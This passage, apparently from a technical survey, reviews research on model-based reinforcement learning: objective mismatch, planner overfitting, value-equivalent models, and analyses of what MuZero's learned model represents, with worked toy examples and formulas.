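Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied models trained only on prediction. They use "objective mismatch" to mean training a model to maximize likelihood and then using it to maximize reward. They planned with the cross-entropy method and compared 1,000 models of cartpole, a pole-balancing task, with 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

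Models that assigned higher likelihood to expert trajectories tended to earn more reward. This relationship weakened as the test data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on data representing the whole space. Narrow training data can explain part of this, because the models learned mostly from states the agent visited, and their accuracy elsewhere had little bearing on the task.

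A second experiment held the data and the planner fixed. Lambert and colleagues took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. The planned controls differed from the originals mainly in a peak around step 25. An error at one moment barely changes an average over the validation data, but a single bad decision can ruin a balancing attempt.

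Models with the same likelihood on that dataset can therefore perform differently, so training for prediction doesn't necessarily select the best model for control. *The Value-Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, gives an example in which a value-equivalent model, one that produces the same value updates as the environment, leads to a better policy than the maximum-likelihood model. Training through a planner has the reverse problem, because models that perform equally well can make different predictions.

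Lambert and colleagues also varied how narrow the data were. They sampled 25 million cartpole transitions from across the state space and built training sets of 10 to 2,500 points at various distances from an expert's trajectory. Giving less weight to distant points improved performance with small training sets, though the results became more variable with large ones. But when all the points were very close to the expert's trajectory, performance declined, because the controller's randomness took the agent into states the model hadn't learned. Even for one task, the data have to cover likely mistakes as well as the expert's trajectory. The weighting also requires an expert trajectory, which an agent learning a new task doesn't have.

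### When a stronger planner does worse

A planner can also do harm by optimising so well that its behaviour exploits errors in the model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this "planner overfitting".

Their analysis treats a weaker planner as one that considers a smaller set of policies $\Pi$. Let $V^p$ be the real value of policy $p$ and $\hat V^p$ its value according to the model. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy overall, $\rho$ is the best in $\Pi$, and $\hat\rho$ is the one in $\Pi$ that looks best on the model, then

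$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\rho} \;\le\; \big(V^{\pi^*} - V^{\rho}\big) + 2 \max_{p \in \Pi} \big|V^p - \hat V^p\big|$$

The term in brackets is the loss from using a weaker planner, and it falls as $\Pi$ grows. The last term is twice the model's largest error in evaluating any policy in the set, and it rises as $\Pi$ grows. An intermediate planner can therefore be best. As the model becomes more accurate, the last term shrinks and stronger planning becomes safer.

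Arumugam and colleagues found this pattern in random environments with ten states and two actions, using models built from 5 to 50 short trajectories. Planning with a discount factor below the true 0.99 gave better results, and the best discount factor rose with the amount of data. Adding random actions to the plans had a similar effect.

Their larger experiment used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task. They trained a small neural network model on 40,000 episodes, then used it to train policies with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units. Larger policies scored better on the model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse on the actual task. The experiment shows that more search can hurt, but it doesn't show why the model was wrong. Narrow data and limited capacity are both possible causes, because the data came from the policies of one learning agent and the model had only two hidden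 layers of 32 units each.

Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, provide better evidence that narrow data are involved. After five episodes of training on half-cheetah, their planner found action sequences with high predicted rewards that didn't materialise in the simulator. They trained a second network to recognise transitions similar to those in the data, and made the planner maximise

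$$\sum_\tau \big[r(s_\tau, a_\tau) - \lambda E(s_\tau, a_\tau, s_{\tau+1})\big]$$

where $E$ is high for unfamiliar transitions and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The predicted and actual rewards then stayed close together. On a set of models trained for 300 episodes, the penalty raised the average return from 10,955 to 13,052, although each figure had a spread of about 2,800. The models themselves didn't change. Tasks with few control variables showed no improvement.

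Planner overfitting occurs when the planner is too strong for an inaccurate model, and the remedy is better data or less planning. If the model is instead compensating for a planner too weak to plan well even with the true model, the remedy is to plan more and retrain the model with the stronger planner.

If behaviour gets worse when the planner is given more steps, the planner may be exploiting ordinary prediction errors, or the model may contain a correction for the old horizon, like the corridor model that misled a three-step planner. Running the stronger planner on a separate model, trained on prediction with plenty of broad data, helps to separate these explanations. If the original model had a correction for the old horizon, the stronger planner should work well with the separate model. If the planner still fails, the separate model may be too small, or the planner may have some other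 weakness.

### An experiment with two possible causes

Real systems often have several of these problems at once. In *Should Models Be Accurate?*, Saleh, Martin and colleagues (2022) trained a model through a limited planner in an environment that the model couldn't represent. They used Dyna, in which the agent updates its value estimates from real transitions and then from ones the model generates.

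They first prove that a false model can reduce the number of updates needed for planning. Suppose $k$ states have the same value and the same outgoing transitions. An accurate model has to generate a transition from each state, which takes $k$ updates. A false model that merges them into one imaginary state can get the same result in one update. This inaccuracy helps only when planning updates are limited, since both models reach the same values with unlimited updates.

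Their experiment used a hallway of 18 cells where wind pushed the agent along and the reward rule changed every 300 episodes. The agent only had to predict its future reward, and it made five planning updates after each real step. To train the model, the researchers ran planning updates on its imaginary transitions, measured how well the resulting values fitted a real transition, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. Over the last 600 of 15,000 episodes, this agent predicted its rewards more accurately than one that replayed only real transitions unaffected by the rule change.

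The result could come from the small planning budget, as in the proof. It could also come from misspecification, because the agent's state didn't include the current reward rule, so no model based on that state could be fully accurate. Saleh and colleagues kept the budget at five updates and the rule hidden throughout, which leaves both explanations open. Repeating the experiment with fifty updates would test the effect of the budget, and adding the rule to the agent's state would test the effect of misspecification.

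## When does this kind of training recover the true model?

In the gambling example, the model that always predicts state C has a loss of zero because the loss uses only one set of values: 10 for A, 0 for B and 6 for C. Suppose the model must also be right for a second set: 0 for A, 10 for B and 6 for C. The risky action is then really worth 4, but the model that predicts C still gives 6, so it fails. If a model gives the three states probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, the requirements are

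$$10a + 6c = 6, \qquad 10b + 6c = 4, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

and the only solution is the truth, $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.4$ and $c = 0$. Here, one more set of values removes the under-determination completely.

### Value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues generalised this idea in 2020. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman update is

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

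This is the value iteration update with an average over the policy's actions in place of the maximum. Let $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ be the same update computed with a learned model. Now choose the policies that matter, $\Pi$, and the functions that matter, $\mathcal{V}$. The model is value equivalent to the environment for that choice if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

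Each policy or function added to the sets is another requirement on the model, so enlarging the sets can rule out models but never add any. The true model meets every requirement by definition, so it is never ruled out if the model class contains it. Some additions rule out nothing: with known rewards, for instance, a model that is right for $v$ is also right for $2v$, so adding $2v$ to a set that already contains $v$ has no effect.

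The set of policies and the set of value functions used to test the model both matter. Suppose an agent stands at a junction where going left leads to a dead end worth 0 and going right leads to a goal worth 10, and the learned model has the two actions swapped. For a policy that picks left or right by coin toss, the average is 5 in both the model and the environment, so the model passes, and it would pass whatever the two places were worth. For a policy that always goes right, the value is 10 in the environment but 0 in the model, so the model fails. A planner using this model would choose left and send the agent to the dead end.

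To rule out such errors, $\Pi$ must contain policies that together take every action in every state. One policy per action is enough. $\mathcal{V}$ must also contain as many linearly independent functions as there are states. Grimm and colleagues show that only the true model then remains, or no model if the class doesn't contain the true one.

In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 39,600 degrees of freedom. According to a bound in the same paper, ten independent functions, combined with a policy for each action, can leave as many as 36,000 of them undetermined. Grimm and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because a small model can leave out whatever the planner doesn't need.

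### Proper value equivalence

A planner usually applies the update many times, and errors in single updates may cancel. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto et al., 2021) therefore compares models after $k$ updates. As $k$ grows, the result converges to the policy's long-run value $v_\pi$ regardless of the starting function, so the definition no longer needs $\mathcal{V}$. A model is properly value equivalent if it gives every policy in $\Pi$ the correct long-run value.

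This is a weaker requirement, and false models can meet it even when $\Pi$ contains every possible policy. In a grid of four rooms, Grimm and colleagues trained a model with this objective and then followed the optimal policy in that model. The agent made many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow. They also trained 120 models from random starting points with different values of $k$, and the finished models differed more from one another as $k$ grew. If some part of the state never affects the reward, such as the background of an image, the model can predict anything about it.

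An exact planner can still find an optimal policy using any of these models. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives the right value to every deterministic policy, then any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. So a model can support perfect planning and give correct values for all those policies without being true.

The false models survive because all the policies share one reward function. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$, and let $r$ list the rewards. Then

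$$v_\pi = r + \gamma P_\pi v_\pi$$

A single reward function gives one equation for each state, which is too few to determine a whole row of $P_\pi$. With as many linearly independent reward functions as states, the value functions are also linearly independent and together determine $P_\pi$ completely, as long as the model has the right rewards. Repeating this with one policy for each action determines every transition, so training on enough different tasks can, in principle, recover the true transitions.

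### What changes with a limited planner

These results compare exact updates, with the same calculation on both sides. Training through a limited planner makes a different comparison. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the value iteration update and the planner applies it $K$ times starting from $v_0$, training aims for something like

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^K v_0 = V^*$$

The left side is the planner's truncated output, and the right side is the true long-run value. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that they can differ in this way and classify value iteration networks as a case where they do.

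The true model satisfies this equation only if $K$ updates are enough to reach $V^*$. Otherwise, the training requirements exclude the true model, and adding more requirements won't change that.

The 2021 paper includes a bound that shows where the leaf value comes in. Suppose the planner applies $k$ updates to a leaf value $v$ using the model, and training compares the result with $n$ updates in the environment. Then

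$$\|v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v_\pi\| \;\le\; (\gamma^k + \gamma^n)\,\|v_\pi - v\| + \|\mathcal{T}_\pi^n v - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v\|$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest error in any state. The left side measures the model's error when the leaf values are correct. Training reduces the last term. The middle term is the error in the leaf value, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the horizons grow.

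In the four-cell corridor, the two-step planner has no leaf value, so $v = 0$, which is wrong by up to 10. With $n$ unlimited, the middle term is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, large enough to allow a false model. The flexible model from earlier, with a 90% chance of a double step in cell 0 and none in cell 1, makes the last term exactly zero, but with correct leaf values it gives 8.91 for walking from cell 0, where the true value is 8.1. If the leaf values are correct during training, the middle term disappears and the true model fits for any $k$ and $n$.

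### A corridor with two goals

We can see how much a second task helps by adding one to the corridor. In the original task, the goal worth 10 is in cell 3, and the two-step planner needs a false probability of double steps, $p = 0.684$, to value the walk correctly. In the new task, the goal worth 10 is in cell 1 and cell 3 is empty. Both tasks have the reward of 1 in cell 0.

Now one step to the right earns 10. But the model with $p = 0.684$ predicts that the agent will usually jump over the goal, so the move's predicted value is $10(1-p) = 3.16$. The table shows the two-step planner's value for walking under three models.

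| Probability of a double step | Goal in cell 3 (true value 8.1) | Goal in cell 1 (true value 10) |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0$ (true model) | 0 | 10 |
| $p = 0.35$ | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| $p = 0.684$ | 8.1 | 3.16 |

The new task requires $p = 0$ and the old one requires $p = 0.684$, so no single $p$ fits both. Minimising the sum of the squared errors,

$$\big[9(2p - p^2) - 8.1\big]^2 + \big[10(1-p) - 10\big]^2$$

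gives $p \approx 0.35$. The second task has roughly halved the distortion, but the planner now has the wrong value for both goals.

The other training signals give similar results. When the planner imitates a demonstrator who always walks, the best $p$ is 1 for the single task and about 0.41 for both tasks weighted equally. If training uses only the reward collected, every $p$ between 0.057 and 0.9 is equally good, because the agent walks to both goals.

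A more flexible model, with a separate $p$ for each cell, can avoid the compromise. Setting $p$ to 0 in cell 0 and 0.9 in cell 1 gives both goals the right value from cell 0. The second task has then only moved the error one cell to the right. A third task with a goal in cell 2 would reveal this error, because the model gives that goal a value of 0.9 and the true value is 9. No model can fit all three tasks from cell 0 with a two-step planner.

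With a three-step planner, the second task works as the theory suggests. On the original task alone, a model with $p = 1$ and a goal reward of 9 was as good as the true model. That model assigns a value of 0 to a goal in cell 1, so the second task rules it out. If the two tasks share one adjustable goal reward, only $p = 0$ and a reward of 10 give the right value for both.

### A loss that prefers the wrong model

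Even with an adequate planner and plenty of data, a false model can achieve the lowest loss. An agent rarely knows the average value of the next state, so training often compares one state sampled from the model with one observed in the environment. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that with a stochastic model, this substitution can mean that the correct model no longer minimises the loss.

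The gambling example shows why. The true model draws A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%, and so does the environment. The two draws disagree 48% of the time, and each disagreement costs $10^2$, so the average loss is 48. The model that always predicts C has an average loss of

$$0.6 \times (10-6)^2 + 0.4 \times (0-6)^2 = 24$$

So the sampled loss is lower for the false model, although both models have the right average. The difference of 24 is the variance of the value under the true model's predictions. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing several states from the model, estimating this variance and subtracting it. The two models then have equal loss, so the true model is acceptable again, but selecting it over the false one still requires other tasks or a prediction loss.

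The problem can also affect leaf values. If they are trained only with the same sampled loss, it compares the value of a state drawn from the model with a target from a separate draw in the environment. In the gambling example, this would push the values of both A and B towards 6, even with a perfect model. Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning the values with an ordinary loss that compares each state with its own outcome.

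### Recovering a model from competent behaviour

We can also ask what a finished agent's behaviour implies, rather than which models a training objective accepts. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is good enough at enough long tasks, an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

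The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent fully observes, with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a state eventually or on the next step, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent's policy is deterministic, and for every goal up to depth $n$ its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The recovered probability $\hat P$ of any transition then satisfies

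$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.3 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.068 at depth 101 and 0.022 at depth 1,001. For a transition with probability 0.01, the limit on the error at depth 101 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a capable agent can still have a poor model of rare events.

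In the proof, the agent's first action is a bet on how often a transition will happen. To estimate how often action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, the observer uses a goal that requires the agent to try the action ten times. The agent's first action determines whether it succeeds when the transition happens at most $k$ times or when it happens more than $k$ times. With a true probability of 0.3, the chance of at most two transitions is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. As $k$ increases, a perfect agent therefore switches to betting on "at most $k$" at $k = 3$, and the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. More tries give a finer estimate, which is why depth matters. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late.

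This argument requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also show that a policy that is optimal for goals due on the next step reveals nothing definite about the probabilities, because such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is.

The method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth tested, the agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell with depth at about the rate in the formula. This suggests that good average performance can be enough to recover a fairly accurate model, at least in a small environment.

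*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. In the second extension, the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying environment. The proof for partially observed environments also relies on the agent having unlimited time, since it can then do as well as possible by wandering at random after its first action. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if there were a penalty for taking longer. The corridor and maze tasks have such a penalty, because later rewards are worth less.

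### The recovered model and the stored model

The theorem doesn't imply that the agent's world model is accurate. Suppose an action has two outcomes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a faulty planner squares every probability it reads from the model, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that stores 2/3 and 1/3 compensates exactly, because the squares are in the ratio 4 to 1. If the planner is otherwise perfect, the agent can place every bet correctly, and the observer would recover 0.8 from its behaviour even though the model stores 2/3.

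Richens and colleagues also distinguish the environment's dynamics, which their method recovers, from the model the agent uses to choose its actions, which can be different. They add that if the agent is instead nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound.

Together, the two versions give a condition for the stored model to be accurate. Suppose an agent is nearly optimal both in the environment and according to its stored model, and that the environment and the model both meet the theorem's assumptions. The procedure produces only one estimate from the agent's policy, and the probabilities in the environment and the model must both be close to it, so they must be close to each other. At depth 1,001 with $\delta = 0.1$, each is within 0.024 of the estimate, so no stored probability can be wrong by more than 0.05. The planner that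 squares probabilities fails the second requirement, because its bets are poor according to its stored model.

### Conditions for an accurate model

An engineer who trains a model through a planner can expect it to be accurate if several conditions hold together:

- The model class contains the true model. If it doesn't, training has to choose among false ones.
- The tasks have different rewards and between them require every action. Many policies for a single task aren't enough, as the diagonal moves in the four-room grid show.
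- The data cover the states where the model needs to be accurate. Value equivalence compares updates in every state, but in practice training can check only the states in its samples.
- The loss is lowest for models with the correct values. A sampled loss may need the correction for variance.
- The planner chooses well and computes the right values when it runs on the true model, either because its horizon is long enough or because its leaf values are correct. If this condition fails, the true model may no longer be the optimum, even when all the others hold.

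## What has been found inside MuZero's learned model?

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, is the best-known system that plans with a learned model without comparing that model's states with real ones. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and it also plays Atari games. MuZero is an indirect case because its training doesn't pass gradients through the planner, but researchers have measured the errors in its model, which makes it seem a good place to look for compensation in tasks larger than a maze.

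### How MuZero trains

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes three networks that are trained together. The representation network turns recent observations, such as the last few screens of a game, into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs its value and a policy (a probability for each action).

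MuZero chooses each action by running Monte Carlo tree search on this model, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each simulation ends at a new hidden state, where the prediction network supplies the leaf value.

To train the networks, the system takes a recorded stretch of play and encodes its first observation. It then applies the dynamics network $K = 5$ times, using the actions that the agent really took. The loss, apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing, is

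$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big]$$

Here $r^k$, $v^k$ and $p^k$ are the reward, value and policy that the networks predict after $k$ imagined steps. The reward target $u_{t+k}$ is the reward the agent received. The policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ is the share of search visits each action received at that point in the game. In board games, the value target $z_{t+k}$ is the final result. In Atari games, it is the sum of the next few real rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after those.

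MuZero's loss doesn't require the hidden state to match the real one, or to hold enough information to reconstruct the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the agent can therefore invent whatever internal rules lead to the most accurate planning. But the loss measures the accuracy of three kinds of prediction, not planning itself. Two of these, rewards and values, have defined meanings, so we can check them against the environment.

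### How the search affects the model

The gradient runs from the prediction errors back through the five applications of the dynamics network, but not through the search tree, because the visit counts enter the loss as fixed numbers. Training therefore never computes how a small change in the model would have changed the search's choice, which is the middle factor in the chain rule for training through a planner. The search affects the model only by supplying targets and choosing the actions, which determine what appears in the training data.

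In the four-cell corridor, training through a two-step planner favoured false double steps, but MuZero's loss penalises them. A model with double steps predicts an early reward of 10 after two moves right from cell 0, while those moves earn nothing in the recorded data.

MuZero can make up for the short horizon with its leaf values, so the rewards and transitions can stay correct. If the agent occasionally walks to the reward of 10, the prediction network learns that cell 1 is worth 9, and the search then selects walking.

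Even if a weak search produces bad policy targets, a hidden state that tracked the agent's true position would let the network predict them, so these targets do little to favor a false model. In a deterministic environment, an accurate model should be close to an optimum of this loss, but so should many inaccurate models that make the same predictions on the training data. We therefore expect to find errors from under-determination and narrow data more readily than errors that compensate for the search.

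### Errors away from the agent's own policy

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured these errors in the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of the first two tasks and 20 on Breakout, and saved the networks at several points in training.

Their measure compares the rewards that a sequence of $h$ actions earns in the environment with the rewards that the model predicts for it:

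$$\Big| \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u_{t+k+1} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r^{k+1} \Big|$$

The measure used to evaluate a policy is the difference averaged over the action sequences that the policy would produce in the real environment. It doesn't use the value network, so a good leaf value can't hide a mistake in the model.

He and colleagues first evaluated each agent's own policy, which had collected its training data. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest they tested, which was ten steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five for Breakout. Training had unrolled the model for the same numbers of steps, so it made errors even at the depths and under the policy it had trained on. They conclude that the trained models are not value-equivalent. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still describes MuZero's model as value-equivalent,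 which is a fair description of the aim.

They then checked every possible action sequence of eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other tasks. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. They also used the model from one point in training to evaluate the agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the agent learned later. Search is supposed to find such improvements, but it can't do so reliably if the model undervalues them.

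This pattern fits narrow training data and doesn't point to the planner's horizon as the cause.

The errors also affected planning. The search normally chooses which action $a$ to explore in a hidden state $s$ by maximising

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a|s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the action's average value so far, $N$ counts visits, $c$ sets the amount of exploration, and $p(a|s)$ comes from the prediction network. This last factor is the policy prior, which steers the search towards actions that the agent already favours.

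He et al. replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all actions and the leaf values with random trajectories in the model, so that the search relied on the model alone. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but far less well than the same search on the true model. Restoring the prior helped, and with enough simulations the search then beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

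The prior normally saves time by ruling out poor moves. In Cart Pole, it also kept the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model was more accurate. The trajectories that the search explored with the prior had smaller value errors than those it explored without it.

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the guided search also improved on the prior much more with the true model than with the learned one. Under the test from the section on causes, this means the learned model was limiting the planner, not compensating for it. The result isn't conclusive, because He and colleagues tested a search with no value network, unlike the search used in training.

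### How much the search contributes after training

If an agent hardly needs its search, its score is weak evidence of its model's accuracy. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested how much MuZero needs its search on eight tasks, by allowing search in some parts of the process and restricting it in others. In the table below, 100 is the score of full MuZero and 0 is that of an untrained agent. All three columns are for agents that acted without search at test time, using only the policy from the prediction network.

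| Task | Full search for training targets only | Full search for collecting data only | Full search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
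| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

When agents used search throughout training but not at test time, the median agent kept 90.3% of the full score. Scores dropped sharply only in Acrobot and Go. In the other tasks, search helped mainly by improving the policy during training, and the model could have many errors that the final score would not reveal.

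Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two steps during training and still got reasonable performance in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees did better in both. This is consistent with the leaf value making up for much of a short horizon, as it does in the corridor.

The leaf values also contain errors. Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search at test time with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy prior. Performance collapsed even when the search used the real simulator, so the learned dynamics could not be the cause. The researchers attribute the collapse to inaccurate values for actions that the agent rarely takes. The prior therefore protects the search from errors in the leaf values as well as errors in the dynamics network.

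### Turning hidden states back into pictures

Reward errors don't show what a model has got wrong. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder network to turn hidden states back into game boards or screens. They did this for 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

The researchers trained the decoder jointly with MuZero's networks, so its loss also affected the hidden states. For the Atari games, they gave this loss a weight of 25 and added a second loss that pulled each predicted hidden state towards the encoding of the real next observation. These agents played about as well as ordinary MuZero, with small gains in the board games and mixed results in Atari. But their hidden states had to carry information that ordinary MuZero can leave out, so the decoded images probably make ordinary MuZero's hidden states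 look more informative than they are.

In the board games, the decoded positions stayed clear for a few predicted moves but were blurred by the twentieth. Even when the model predicted a whole game from the opening position, the decoded boards followed the real ones fairly closely. The Atari models drifted much sooner. Small moving objects, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pacman, blurred or vanished, and the errors grew considerably beyond the five steps used in training. In Breakout, the decoder often couldn't recover the ball even from the encoding of a real screen, before the dynamics network had predicted anything. Some of the detail must therefore be lost in the representation network or the decoder.

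Guei and colleagues also decoded the positions inside a Gomoku search tree. Some were impossible because the search had placed a stone on an occupied point or continued playing after someone had won. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black already had, but the predicted value still correctly favoured Black. Across 500 games, values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. The model misrepresented the rules in these branches but kept the information that mattered for choosing a move.

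Averaging can also reduce value errors. Tree search scores a move by the mean of many leaf values. In Go, these values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging over 15 or 30 predicted steps gave a much smaller error than using single values. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were consistently in one direction. However, they stayed within a narrow range, so they may not have changed the ranking of the actions.

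In all these cases the planner makes up for errors in the model, which is the reverse of what happened in the maze experiments.

### A loss that favours too little randomness

The training loss itself can produce a false model with any planner. In the previous section, a loss that compared single random draws was lower for a false model, but that model still had the right average value. Voelcker and colleagues prove that with stochastic models, the MuZero loss can also be lower for a model with wrong values than for an available model with the right ones. They call such a loss uncalibrated.

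This happens in the gambling example if we remove state C, which was worth exactly the average. The risky action then leads either to state A, worth 10, with probability 0.6, or to state B, worth 0. If $q$ is the model's probability of A, the average squared error is

$$100\,\big[\,0.4\,q + 0.6\,(1-q)\,\big] = 60 - 20q$$

The true model, with $q = 0.6$, still has a loss of 48, but the loss is lowest, at 40, when $q = 1$ and the model predicts A every time. The predicted value of the risky action is then 10 instead of 6, so the agent would choose it over a safe action worth 7.

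The variance correction from the previous section subtracts $100\,q(1-q)$ here, and the corrected loss

$$100\,q^2 - 120\,q + 60$$

is lowest at $q = 0.6$. Averaging several draws from the model would also help. With four draws and no correction, the best $q$ is about 0.63.

The original MuZero avoids this problem because its dynamics network is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can give correct values even in a random environment if the states form a continuous space and the transitions, encoding and value function vary smoothly. Some hidden state between the best and worst must then have exactly the average value, and the model can always predict that state. Such a model has the right values but isn't faithful, like the model that always predicted state C.

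Voelcker and colleagues tested the correction on 1,000 small random environments with 50 states each. It reliably gave the lowest value errors, except where transitions were almost deterministic and there was little randomness to lose. They then tested it on seven difficult control tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, using a system that needs less computation than the original MuZero but has the same kind of loss. The correction clearly helped on the humanoid tasks when the loss trained both the model and the values, but made less difference when the loss trained only the model. This suggests that wrong values did more harm than wrong transitions.

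The comparison between stochastic and deterministic models was less clear. A deterministic model did best overall on the humanoid tasks, but stochastic models did better on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that the randomness makes it harder for the agent to exploit errors in the model. A model that predicts randomness where there is none can therefore be useful for reasons unrelated to a short planning horizon.

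### Changing the search budget

In Go, MuZero played better when it searched for longer than it had in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with about 0.1 seconds of search per move and tested it with up to 10 seconds. It kept pace with AlphaZero, its predecessor, which searches using the real rules. Guei and colleagues trained their Go and Gomoku agents with only 16 simulations per move, and these also played better with more. If MuZero's model contained a correction for a small search, a larger search should eventually make the agent worse, as a third planning step could in the corridor.

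Results in other games are less favourable. Guei and colleagues found that their Breakout and Ms. Pacman agents got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. Hamrick and colleagues increased the number of simulations from between 10 and 50 in training to 625, and the median score in seven of their tasks fell by 4.7 points. Scores improved slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban but fell in Minipacman.

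Minipacman also shows why such a fall isn't good evidence of compensation. When Hamrick and colleagues tested agents on new mazes, scores began to fall after 125 simulations with the learned model and at 3,125 with the real simulator. A larger search can therefore lower scores even with perfect transitions, probably because it reaches more states where the values and the policy prior are wrong. The earlier fall with the learned model suggests that its errors add to the problem, but ordinary prediction errors that build up over long sequences would explain that.

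Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's learned model with the simulator in the original tasks, keeping the usual search and the trained values and prior. The score rose by a median of about 2 points. In Ms. Pacman it more than doubled at 625 simulations, although part of that gain may be unfair because the simulator contains information that the screen doesn't show, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again. If the learned model had been correcting the search's mistakes, replacing it should have lowered the score, so this is the best evidence that MuZero's transitions weren't compensating for its search. It can't rule out compensation in the leaf values, which weren't replaced.

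To test directly whether a smaller search produces a less accurate model, researchers would have to vary the search budget during training and then measure the model's accuracy. Two of these studies varied the budget. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained agents on Ms. Pacman and found that even six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions, were enough to learn an effective policy, though more simulations gave much higher scores. Hamrick and colleagues varied the training budget in all eight tasks and found that more search generally helped up to a point, but that searching beyond it did harm in many of them. Both studies reported scores but not the models' accuracy, so they don't answer the question.

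Measuring accuracy in those experiments would not separate the effect of the search from the effect of the training data. An agent with a small search plays differently, so its model learns from different data, and He and colleagues found that the data matter a great deal. A fair comparison would train every model on the same recorded games, compute their targets with different search budgets, and measure reward errors on the same action sequences. It would also test each model with every budget. If the models contained corrections for the search, each should work best with the budget that produced its targets, even when a larger search was available.

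## What can a learned model tell us about the environment?

An agent may plan well with a learned model that does not describe the environment accurately. The model's transitions and rewards seem to be the agent's representation of the environment, because the agent uses them to choose its actions. If they are accurate, an engineer could look up which routes are dangerous without running the agent.

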